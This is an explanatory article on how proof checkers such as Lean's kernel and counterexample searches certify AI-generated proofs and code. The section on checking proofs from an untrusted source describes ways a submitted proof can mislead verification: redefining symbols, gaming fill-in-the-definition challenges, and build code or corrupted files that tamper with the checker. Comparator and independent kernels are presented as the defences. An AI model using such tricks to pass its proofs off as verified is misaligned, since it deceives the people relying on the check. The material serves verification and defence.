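# Machine checking of AI-generated proofs and code: proof checkers and counterexample search

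## What a checked proof and a counterexample each show

Machine checking uses a computer program to evaluate a claim about mathematics or the behavior of software. A proof checker examines a finished argument for the claim and accepts it only if every step follows a fixed rule. Counterexample search looks for a case in which the claim is false. Both techniques are older than modern AI, but they matter more now because people have to decide whether to accept AI-written proofs and programs that nobody has time to read.

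In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check the logic of a proof, rather than as an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge considers the proof far too long for any human to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced a day later that it had full confidence in the result. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

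Sheer volume causes the same difficulty. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its AI. It withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. The Indian Express, which reported the withdrawal, also described the review of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. The proof ran to hundreds of pages plus extensive computer calculations, and after years of review the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof. Hales then turned to machine checking, which took about 20 work-years.

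Anyone who wants to run code that has been proved correct has to decide how much to rely on the proof, just as anyone who wants to cite a theorem does. For example, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), described in the slides *Lean* how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct.

### Statements, models and derivations

Before a machine can check a claim made in ordinary prose, somebody has to rewrite it as a formal statement, in a language precise enough for the machine to check. Whether a formal statement is true or false usually depends on the concrete structure it is about, which logicians call a model.

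One of the simplest models is a magma, which is a set with one operation, written ∘, that combines any two elements, in order, into an element of the same set. The integers form one magma with addition and another with subtraction. The commutative law, "x∘y = y∘x for all x and y", is true in the first but false in the second, since 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 differ.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a collaboration that settled some 22 million claims about such laws. By the paper's definitions, a magma satisfies a law if the law holds whichever elements replace its letters, and one law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Nobody can check every magma one at a time, because there are infinitely many, and many of them have infinitely many elements.

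A derivation is a finite sequence of steps from axioms to a formal statement, where each step follows a fixed rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the idea to a definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. In Hilbert's version, a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". Checking the list takes patience but no insight, because one only has to find the axiom or the earlier pair for each line. Nesterov adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has tried to submit an article in this form. Published proofs leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in, so a human proof needs translation before a machine can check it.

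Proofs about magma laws use only a few rules. A step may replace a letter with any expression, as long as the same expression replaces that letter everywhere in the law. A step may also replace an expression with another that an earlier step has shown to be equal.

### One claim proved and one refuted

Take the law

x∘y = z∘w for all x, y, z, w.

The law x∘y = z∘w makes the operation constant, meaning that it gives the same element for every pair of inputs. Substituting y for z and x for w gives x∘y = y∘x, so the law implies commutativity in one step. Another substitution gives the associative law, (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z), because the left side is the product of x∘y and z, the right side is the product of x and y∘z, and the constant law makes any two products equal.

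Now the claim that every commutative operation is associative. Ordinary addition and multiplication have both properties, so the claim has some appeal. It is false, and a set of two elements is enough to refute it. The operation NAND, familiar from computer circuits, yields 0 when both inputs are 1 and yields 1 otherwise:

| ∘ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so the operation is commutative. But (0∘0)∘1 = 1∘1 = 0, while 0∘(0∘1) = 0∘1 = 1. The assumption holds in this model and the conclusion fails, so the model is a counterexample, which logicians also call a countermodel.

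Eight of the sixteen binary operations on a two-element set are commutative, and six of those eight are also associative, including AND, OR and exclusive-or. Someone who tested only those three would find no counterexample to the false claim that every commutative operation is associative.

### What each result settles

The derivation from the constant law does not depend on any particular magma, so it holds in every magma that satisfies the law, including infinite ones and ones no mathematician has described. This follows from soundness, which means that everything the proof system derives is true in every model it is meant to cover. Equational proofs are sound because each step preserves truth. A law that holds for all elements of a magma still holds when its variables are replaced with particular expressions, and replacing part of an expression with something equal does not change the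 expression's value.

Completeness is the converse property that everything true in every such model can be derived. For laws about magmas, it is a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff. Bolan and colleagues state that one law implies another exactly when a finite number of substitutions and rewrites, using the first law, turns the left side of the second into its right side. Soundness and completeness together mean that each claim of this kind has either a derivation or a counterexample, but not both.

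We can't tell from either property whether a derivation or a counterexample exists, or how long it will take to find. For equational laws in general, no algorithm can decide every case. If a year's search for a derivation fails, there may be no derivation, or the search may have needed more time. Likewise, failing to find a counterexample among all small models is inconclusive unless a separate argument shows that any counterexample would have to be among the models tried.

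A counterexample refutes one claim without settling related ones. Bolan and colleagues refuted the claim that law 677, in their numbering, implies law 255 for magmas in general. Despite extensive efforts, the project's participants could neither prove nor refute the narrower claim that the implication holds for all *finite* magmas. They conjecture that it is false. Their failure to find a derivation does not prove this, and they do not present it as proof.

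When a checker rejects a derivation, the argument is faulty, but the claim may still be true and have another proof. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts removed the reason for believing three results without showing that any of them was false. In software, a failing test is a counterexample to the claim that the program is correct on all inputs, but a thousand passing tests don't prove that claim, just as the six well-behaved operations above don't prove a general rule. De Moura drew this contrast about the zlib code, where the AI had run the test suite but the proof covered inputs that had not been tested.

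### Finding and checking

A proof checker checks a finished derivation but does not search for one. Bolan and colleagues mention the law x = (y∘x)∘((x∘z)∘z), which forces all elements of a magma to be equal. Mathematicians know several proofs of this, all found with the help of computers, but each line of a written proof is quick to verify. Similarly, finding the counterexample above requires someone to think of NAND or search through the tables, but confirming that it works takes only a glance at the table and two short calculations.

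This is why the source of a proof need not be trustworthy. It may have guessed, or failed many times before finding the proof. Course notes from MIT describe everything in Lean outside the kernel, the small part that does the final checking, as "untrusted search", including code from language models. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a user can also export a finished proof and have a separate program check it on another machine.

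In an earlier project, in August 2026, Anthropic set Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper. Claude worked largely on its own for eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was one line, the statement of the theorem.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate is a derivation or a counterexample that a machine can check. Accepting one still means judging whether the checker is correct, whether the formal statement matches what people meant, and whether the certificate reveals how the AI reasoned. Logic alone cannot settle these questions, and the evidence is much stronger on some than on others.

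Even if a checker's rules are sound, the program that applies them can have a soundness bug, a programming error that makes it accept a derivation of a falsehood. Bolan and colleagues call such bugs rare but not unheard of, and Lean has had at least one. Users can also make mistakes when the checker has no bug. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce proofs, warns that Lean lets anyone add a false axiom or mark a missing proof with "sorry", so readers have to use Lean to list the axioms a proof depends on. The usual defence against bugs is to run several checkers written by different people in different languages. For the Riemann proof, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that the result could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That is a strong assurance about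 the derivation, but it assumes that the theorem in the code is the Riemann Hypothesis.

No checker can confirm that by itself, because it has no access to what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line example. It defines a statement named `FermatsLastTheorem`: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The counterexample is valid, but it refutes only the faulty translation. Fermat's theorem is about positive integers and remains true. Refutations therefore depend on the wording of the formal statement as much as proofs do.

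An accurate translation can also cover less than readers assume. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counted around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The zlib theorem, as printed in slides from Lean (2026), is that if the data are no larger than a chosen maximum, compressing and then decompressing them returns the original data. It does not require the compressed version to be smaller, so two programs that merely copied their input would satisfy an equation of the same form. Human readers can catch such things when the statement is short, but Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

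A checker examines only the derivation it receives, not the computation that produced it. Nesterov points out that a trained neural network is a long series of matrix multiplications, and that nobody can look at the matrices of a chess program and explain what insight into chess makes it win. Reading a model's own account of its proof does not solve this problem, because the account can differ from the formal derivation. The Indian Express mentions a preprint on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The preprint argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. If that is right, the check could still establish the theorem as the code states it, but it would not verify the paper's argument.

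## How a proof checker certifies a derivation

Lean processes a theorem in two stages. A large program called the elaborator translates what the user typed into a fully explicit derivation, and the much smaller kernel then checks that derivation. The following theorem, adapted from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), shows that an equation can be turned around:

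```
theorem eq_flip (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line, the statement, introduces two natural numbers, m and n, and gives the name h to the assumption that m = n. The conclusion, n = m, comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof. The word `exact` is a tactic, a command for building part of a derivation. Here it applies the library's symmetry theorem for equality to h.

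### Propositions as types

From these two lines the elaborator produces a proof term, which in slightly shortened form is

`fun m n h => Eq.symm h`

A proof checker is a small program. In many programming languages, every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from natural numbers to natural numbers". Lean extends this idea to logic. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so verifying a proof amounts to type-checking a program.

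A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Hilbert's rule for deriving B from A and "A implies B" becomes applying this function to a proof of A. A proof of "for all n, P(n)" is also a function, which takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n).

The kernel checks the term above from the inside out. The library declares `Eq.symm` as a function that takes a proof of a = b and returns a proof of b = a. Since h has the type m = n, `Eq.symm h` has the type n = m. The surrounding `fun` takes m, n and h as inputs, so the whole term has the type "for all m and n, m = n implies n = m". That is the type in the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the elaborator had supplied h in place of `Eq.symm h`, the kernel would have rejected the term, because h has the type m = n and the statement requires n = m.

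The elaborator's task is harder, because it fills in whatever the user left out and runs tactics, including user-written ones. Mario Carneiro (2024), who wrote a separate Lean checker, notes that the elaborator has its own type checker. He describes the kernel as a backup in case of a bug in the elaborator, which is much bigger and more likely to have one. The kernel rejects a faulty proof term, but if the elaborator gives the statement an unexpected meaning, the kernel checks the proof against that meaning rather than the one the user intended.

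When a user exports a Lean proof for a separate program to check, the file contains the proof term and everything it depends on. *Type Checking in Lean 4* relates this to the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if it produces proof terms in a small kernel language, however complicated its methods for finding them. Anyone can then write a checker for that language without reproducing the rest of Lean.

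### Definitional equality

Comparing two types often requires computation. In Lean, `rfl` proves that any term equals itself, and users can give it as the proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The kernel accepts this because both sides are the same number after it evaluates the addition. Terms are definitionally equal if they agree under rules that let the kernel replace a name with its definition, apply a function to its argument and unfold a recursive function by one step. The rules also make any two proofs of the same proposition equal.

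Many true equations are not definitional. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so that m + 0 is m and m + (k + 1) is (m + k) + 1. The first clause makes n + 0 definitionally equal to n. Neither clause applies to 0 + n when n is a variable, so users prove 0 + n = n as a theorem, by induction.

The kernel's test for definitional equality is sound, meaning it reports two terms as equal only after connecting them by permitted rules. It is also incomplete, because it misses some pairs that the rules make equal, and no algorithm could find them all. Lean allows recursive functions that come with a proof that the recursion ends. Since all proofs of a proposition count as equal, the rules can let such a function keep unfolding on the assumption that it ends. If the assumption is false, the unfolding may never stop. This makes it possible to encode any computer program as a pair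 of terms that are equal exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm decides halting for every program.

In practice the test can accept a = b and b = c but fail on a = c. A group of test cases in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite for Lean checkers, appears to show this. The official kernel accepts the "left" and "right" parts of a chain of equalities but rejects the whole chain. The arena sets no expected answer for these because they are corner cases with no known bearing on soundness. A user who runs into the problem can usually write out the middle step. The incompleteness makes extra work for users but does not let a false theorem through.

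### Theorems as protected data

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, also checks proof terms. HOL Light and Isabelle instead follow the design of LCF, a system that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. In this design, "theorem" is a data type in the language the prover is written in. Other code can obtain a value of that type only by calling a small collection of trusted functions, as *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains.

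Each of these functions carries out an inference rule. For example, one takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns the theorem s = u, or an error if the middle terms do not match. A tactic can be long and badly written without making its theorems less trustworthy, because only the trusted functions can produce theorems.

An LCF-style system can save memory by discarding each step after performing it, but unless it also records the steps, a second checker has no derivation to check. The system's trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for its certificates to be reliable, also includes the programming language, whose type system has to prevent other code from forging a theorem. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* lists the practical advantages of proof terms: people can print them, store them, replay them and deliberately corrupt them to test the checker. A single wrong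 inference rule can make either design unsound.

### Certificates from solvers

Some problems have specialized solvers that are much faster than a general proof assistant. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of several yes-or-no conditions holds, and looks for an assignment that satisfies all of them. An assignment is easy to check. When there is none, the solver can produce a refutation proof, for which LRAT is a common format. Take four clauses:

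1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

No assignment satisfies all four, and a certificate needs only two more lines:

5. a (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the checker assumes a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which violates clause 2, so a must be true. To check line 6, the checker starts from line 5, which makes a true. Clause 3 then forces c to be true, which violates clause 4. Each line lists the earlier clauses in the order the checker needs them, so the checker never has to search. LRAT also allows a solver to add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, as long as the certificate shows that adding it cannot make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable.

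Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses these certificates to prove statements about fixed-width binary numbers, such as the 64-bit integers in ordinary programs. It translates the statement's negation into clauses about individual bits. An external solver then searches for an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. If it finds one, the assignment is a counterexample. Otherwise, it returns an LRAT certificate, which a checker written in Lean verifies. A Lean theorem guarantees that if this checker accepts, the clauses have no solution, so nobody has to trust the solver. However, `bv_decide` runs the checker as compiled code for speed, which enlarges the trusted base (see the section on compiled code below).

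### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

Lean's editor shows blue check marks when the kernel has accepted a theorem, and for a proof written in good faith these are usually enough. The marks also appear when the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere, so the next step is to run `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms used by the theorem and the lemmas it depends on. A normal proof uses at most three axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another makes related elements equal in a quotient, and the third picks an element from any nonempty type. An entry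 called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. The tool lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that a tactic added without a check.

A misleading statement can pass all of these tests. In *A better Lean checker*, Jason Rute (2025) redefined the plus sign for natural numbers to mean multiplication, then proved a theorem that Lean printed as 1 + 0 = 0. The build, lean4checker and the axiom audit reported no problem. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the term it checked was about multiplication and 1 × 0 is 0.

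Comparator is a tool for catching this kind of trick. Lean's developers originally wrote it for competitions in which AI systems submit Lean proofs. The person who wants the theorem writes its statement in a trusted "challenge" file, and the prover submits a separate "solution" file. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation in Lean's package registry, sets out the procedure. Each step guards against a different problem:

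| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Write the statement in a trusted file | A submission that proves something else under the same name |
| Build the submission in a sandbox | Code that alters the trusted file or attacks the computer during the build |
| Export the proof | Malicious code or corrupt files that interfere with the checks |
| Compare the two statements and all the definitions they use | Redefined symbols, such as Rute's plus sign |
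| Compare the axioms with a permitted list | Gaps in the proof and false axioms |
| Replay everything in the kernel | Invalid derivations and theorems that nobody checked |

The sandbox is necessary because building a Lean project runs code from that project. The Xena post describes using one for Anthropic's Fermat proof because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files. The build of 13 million lines then ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Export matters because Lean loads its compiled files straight into memory and follows the pointers in them, so a carefully corrupted file could be used to attack the checker. Comparator reads the exported text instead of loading these files.

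A person still has to read the trusted file. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that formalized a difficult theorem on the convergence of Fourier series. The project made the reading easier by putting its main statements and the definitions they need in one 170-line file, less than 1% of the project, and comparator confirmed that the final theorem matched the file. A reader who knows Lean can check what the result means without reading the proof, though the file also relies on definitions in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

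Some challenges leave a definition for the prover to fill in, and these are easy to game. Reservoir gives the example of defining a proposition and proving it equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover can define the proposition as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. Comparator accepts this, so Reservoir recommends that a person or another program also review the answers to such challenges.

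After a successful run, the user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and hardware it runs on, comparator's own code and the kernel. The user must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, since its code could have altered the challenge file. Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda. Both kernels must then accept the proof, so the result is safe as long as either is correct.

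### What compiled code adds to the trusted base

Lean can sometimes prove a statement by running a program that decides whether it is true. For example, it can confirm that a large number is prime by running a primality test that somebody has proved correct. The kernel can evaluate the test by unfolding definitions, but this may be very slow. The `native_decide` tactic, now also available as `decide +native`, compiles the test to machine code, runs it and adds the answer to the proof through an axiom.

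The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on library annotations that tell the compiler to replace a function with a faster version. If the fast version gives a different answer on even one input, a user can exploit the difference to prove something false, although the kernel's own rules are sound. According to the Lean Language Reference, limited uses inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` are generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and experts have vetted it. General use is riskier, since any library can add another replacement.

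The axiom audit lists the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` for proofs that use native evaluation. Lean4checker and comparator cannot check such proofs because these tools do not have access to the compiler. Anyone who wants a fully independent check has to avoid native evaluation, even if the proof takes longer to run.

### Independent kernels

A second checker helps most when it does not share the first one's bugs. Lean's official kernel is a C++ program. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately in Rust, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* recommends it for cross-checking the official kernel. Carneiro's lean4lean is less independent. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that he derived it directly from the C++ code, so it probably has some of the same bugs.

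In February 2026, Joachim Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers in the arena. By late November the arena listed 36 entries, some of them versions of the same program, in languages that include Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and x86 assembly. Its suite has 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. The results for six of the checkers are:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
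|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 0 | 148 | 0 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 0 | 143 | 7 |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 | 2 | 116 | 1 |

Where a row falls short of 97 or 150, the checker declined the remaining tests, crashed or ran out of time. Accepting an invalid proof is a much more serious error than rejecting a valid one, because even one such acceptance can make a checker worthless against an attacker. Nine of the 36 entries accepted between one and six invalid proofs. One of the valid proofs that lean4lean rejected is the large "navier-stokes-euler", which the official kernel and nanoda both accept. A rejection like this is a reason to look for a bug or a limitation in the checker.

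An AI agent wrote all of the proof checker vow-lean-kernel in Vow, a new programming language for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two invalid proofs.

Cross-checking can be quick. On the arena's standardized measure, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda 16 minutes and the fastest entry, nano-lean, about one minute. But adding more checkers would not help if Lean's rules themselves allowed someone to derive a falsehood, because every checker that implemented the rules faithfully would accept the derivation.

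### Checkers with soundness proofs

Ruling out all bugs in a checker requires a proof about the checker. Such a proof can show that the program follows the written rules of the logic, and it can also show that those rules never lead to a falsehood.

Work on Rocq addressed the first. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a type checker that its developers verified against a formal specification of Rocq's typing rules. They also found a valid case that Rocq's official checker missed, and the Rocq developers fixed the checker. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* has similar aims for Lean. It reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct and progress on formalizing Lean's type theory. The work also uncovered a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

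According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, each have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities present this as an answer to the worry that Lean's logic itself might have a flaw. Proving only that a checker follows Lean's rules could not settle that worry, because the rules might be wrong.

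The usual way to prove such a result is to build a model of Lean's logic out of sets. Each type becomes a set, and each term of that type becomes an element of the set. A proposition becomes a set with one element if it is true and the empty set if it is false. One then proves that every term the checker accepts denotes an element of the set for its type. The set for a false proposition has no elements, so the checker can never accept a proof of it.

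"Relative to set theory" means that the guarantee depends on the axioms used to build the model. Modeling all of Lean's logic requires adding axioms about very large sets to ordinary set theory. Mathematicians widely regard these axioms as consistent, but nobody can prove this without assuming something at least as strong. The communities' statement does not specify which axioms the two proofs use or the exact theorem each establishes.

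The soundness proof must also be checked. Con-leche is a Lean program, and if its proof is also in Lean, a bug in the kernel could in principle let a faulty proof through. Running the proof through other checkers reduces this risk. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept an export named "con-leche", one of the arena's large tests, but the arena's results do not show whether the export contains the soundness proof.

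The program that runs also differs from the one in the theorem. Con-ron is written in Rust, so a proof about it has to describe what Rust code does, and a compiler then has to translate that code faithfully into machine instructions. Unless the proof extends to the machine code, the compiler and the hardware remain in the trusted base. A sound checker need not accept every valid proof. Con-leche and con-ron both accept all of Mathlib, but they decline a large test named "cedar" that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accept.

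## How counterexample search works

The most direct way to look for a counterexample is to try every candidate. A binary operation on n elements is a table with n² cells, and each cell can hold any of the n elements, so there are n^(n²) tables. There are 16 for n = 2 and 19,683 for n = 3, which a laptop can test almost instantly. For n = 4 there are about 4.3 billion, and for n = 5 about 300 quadrillion. Each test also takes longer as n grows, because a law with four variables has n⁴ instances, or 4,096 for n = 8.

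A search that covers only a few tables can refute many claims. Early in the project that settled 22 million claims about magma laws, Nicholas Carlini tried random operations of the form ax² + by² + cxy + dx + ey + f, reduced modulo a small number (*Resolving >60% of cases with non-implications automatically*, 2024). The operation that always gives 0 satisfies 1,556 of the project's 4,694 laws and violates the other 3,138, so it alone refutes about 4.9 million implications, one for each pair of a satisfied law and a violated one. Together, Carlini's operations refuted 13,633,461 implications, or about 62% of the total.

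Carlini also listed some implications that his operations had failed to refute, including that x = ((y∘y)∘(y∘y))∘x implies x = ((x∘x)∘(x∘x))∘x. Another participant pointed out that this one is trivially true, since setting y = x in the first equation gives the second.

### Encoding the search for a SAT solver

A SAT solver can look for a table without listing them all. The encoding uses n³ true-or-false variables, one for each value that each cell could hold. For n = 2 there are eight. Write `t011` for the condition that 0∘1 = 1, `t010` for the condition that 0∘1 = 0, and so on. The following clauses describe a commutative operation that violates the associative law when x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1:

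| Condition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Every cell has a value | `t000` or `t001`; `t010` or `t011`; `t100` or `t101`; `t110` or `t111` |
| No cell has two values | not `t000` or not `t001`; not `t010` or not `t011`; not `t100` or not `t101`; not `t110` or not `t111` |
| The operation is commutative | not `t010` or `t100`; not `t011` or `t101` |
| (0∘0)∘1 differs from 0∘(0∘1) | not `t000` or not `t010`; not `t000` or not `t011`; not `t001` or not `t010` or not `t111`; not `t001` or not `t011` or not `t111` |

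Each clause in the last row rules out a way of filling the table that would make the two sides equal. For example, if 0∘0 = 0 and 0∘1 = 0, both sides are 0, so the first clause rules out that combination.

The solver can now deduce most of the answer. If 0∘0 were 0, the first two clauses in the last row would rule out both possible values of 0∘1, so 0∘0 = 1. The last two clauses force 1∘1 = 0 in the same way. The value of 0∘1 can still be either 0 or 1, and 1∘0 has to match it. Setting both to 1 gives NAND, the counterexample from the first section, and setting both to 0 gives NOR, the only other commutative operation on two elements that is not associative.

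In larger problems the solver often has to guess. It picks a value, works out the consequences and, if it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that excludes the combination of values that caused it. One such clause can eliminate an enormous number of tables.

A full search can't fix x, y and z in advance, so the encoding adds variables that let the solver choose them. For n = 10 it still needs only about a thousand variables, while the number of tables is 10¹⁰⁰. The number of clauses can be a problem, though. Requiring an operation to be associative takes one clause for each choice of x, y, z and the values of x∘y, y∘z and (x∘y)∘z, which is n⁶ clauses, or a million for n = 10. The solver can also take exponentially long. If it finds that the clauses have no solution, its LRAT certificate proves that there is no counterexample with n elements, but there could still be one with n + 1.

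### Model finders and SMT solvers

Mace4, a program by the computer scientist William McCune, searches for finite models of statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". The user enters the assumptions of a claim and the negation of its conclusion, and Mace4 looks for a counterexample with two elements, then three, and so on. An earlier version translated the problem for a SAT solver, but Mace4 works directly on the tables that define the model's operations and relations. It puts a value in an empty cell, uses the entered statements to fill in any cells that now have only one possible value, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

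Such a search would repeat much of its work, because a table with n elements can have up to n! copies that differ only in the names of the elements. Mace4 avoids many of these copies by trying only one of the elements that have not yet appeared in the search, since those elements are interchangeable. The search can still run forever, because some false claims have only infinite counterexamples.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Z3 and cvc5, extend SAT solving to statements about integers, real numbers, machine numbers and other kinds of data. A SAT solver chooses which basic conditions in the problem are true, and a specialized procedure, such as one for arithmetic, checks whether those choices are consistent. If they are, the SMT solver returns a model that gives a value for each unknown.

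To test the claim that x + 1 > x, the user asks a solver for an x with x + 1 ≤ x. If x can be any integer, there is no solution, so the claim is true. If x is an unsigned 8-bit number, the solver returns x = 255, because adding 1 to 255 wraps around to 0. The user can confirm the counterexample with one addition. For some problems, including many that multiply unknown integers, the solver may return "unknown".

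### Random testing

Random testing needs no encoding. QuickCheck, first written for the programming language Haskell, generates random inputs and evaluates a claim on each. Isabelle has a similar tool called Quickcheck, and Lean has a tactic called `plausible`. When `plausible` finds a failure, it tries to simplify the input before showing it to the user. These tools work only if the computer can evaluate the claim on particular values.

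Passing the tests is weak evidence if failures are rare. A claim that fails on one input in a thousand has about a 90% chance of passing 100 independent random tests. Testing only small inputs can also mislead. The number n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 41². Random inputs also rarely satisfy restrictive assumptions. For example, only about one in 3.6 million random lists of ten distinct numbers is sorted, so nearly every random test of a claim about sorted lists leaves the conclusion unchecked. A tester can avoid this by generating sorted lists directly.

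Isabelle's Nitpick searches more systematically. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that Nitpick translates a formula of higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and sets, into a search for a finite relational model. The SAT-based program Kodkod then performs the search. Nitpick often takes more computation than Quickcheck. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a prover that generates large numbers of conjectures, so it runs Quickcheck first and uses Nitpick only on the conjectures that Quickcheck fails to refute.

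*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that tools such as Nitpick and `plausible` have limited use in mathematics because the statements are often too complex for them. For instance, a random tester has no obvious way to evaluate a claim about all continuous functions on the real numbers, and a finite model finder has no obvious finite structure to try.

### Spurious counterexamples

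If the translation into clauses leaves out something relevant, a solver can return an assignment that satisfies every clause but does not refute the original claim. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (September 2026), give an example for `bv_decide`, Lean's tactic for fixed-width binary numbers.

In the example, a, b and d are 8-bit numbers, and g is an unspecified function that takes an 8-bit number and returns an 8-bit number. The assumptions are that d is the bitwise OR of a and b, and that the top two bits of g(d) are 0. The conclusion is that the second-highest bit of g(a OR b) is 0. This follows because d equals a OR b, so g(d) equals g(a OR b).

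`bv_decide` has no definition of g to translate into clauses, so it replaces g(d) with a new variable, p, and g(a OR b) with another, q, without recording any connection between them. A SAT solver can then set a, b, d and p to 0 and q to 64 (01000000 in binary). These values satisfy all the clauses, but d and a OR b are both 0, so g(0) would have to be both 0 and 64.

Lean 4.34.0 lets users avoid the problem by running `bv_decide` inside `grind`, a tactic that keeps track of which expressions are equal. From d = a OR b, `grind` derives g(d) = g(a OR b) and includes this equation in the SAT solver's input, so the solver no longer returns the spurious counterexample.

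Replacing an expression with an unrestricted variable is a form of abstraction. The abstract problem allows every case the original allows, and possibly more. If the solver finds that the abstract problem has no counterexample, the original has none either, so `bv_decide` can use the result as a proof. A counterexample to the abstract problem still has to be checked against the original.

Nitpick represents an infinite type, such as the natural numbers, by a finite part of it. The largest number in this part has no successor within it, so a search limited to this part could wrongly refute the claim that every number has a successor. Nitpick keeps track of values outside this part and warns the user if a counterexample may be spurious.

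### Which claims have a checkable counterexample

Whether a computer can confirm a counterexample to a claim of the form "for all x, P(x)" depends on P.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. An even number N greater than 2 is a counterexample if N − p is not prime for any prime p up to N/2. A computer can check this in a finite number of steps, though the calculation might be long. If the conjecture is false, a program that tests the even numbers in order will find a counterexample, given enough time and memory.

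Some counterexamples are easy to check even when the claim is about infinitely many points. The Jacobian conjecture states that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. In July 2026 Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

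The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232.

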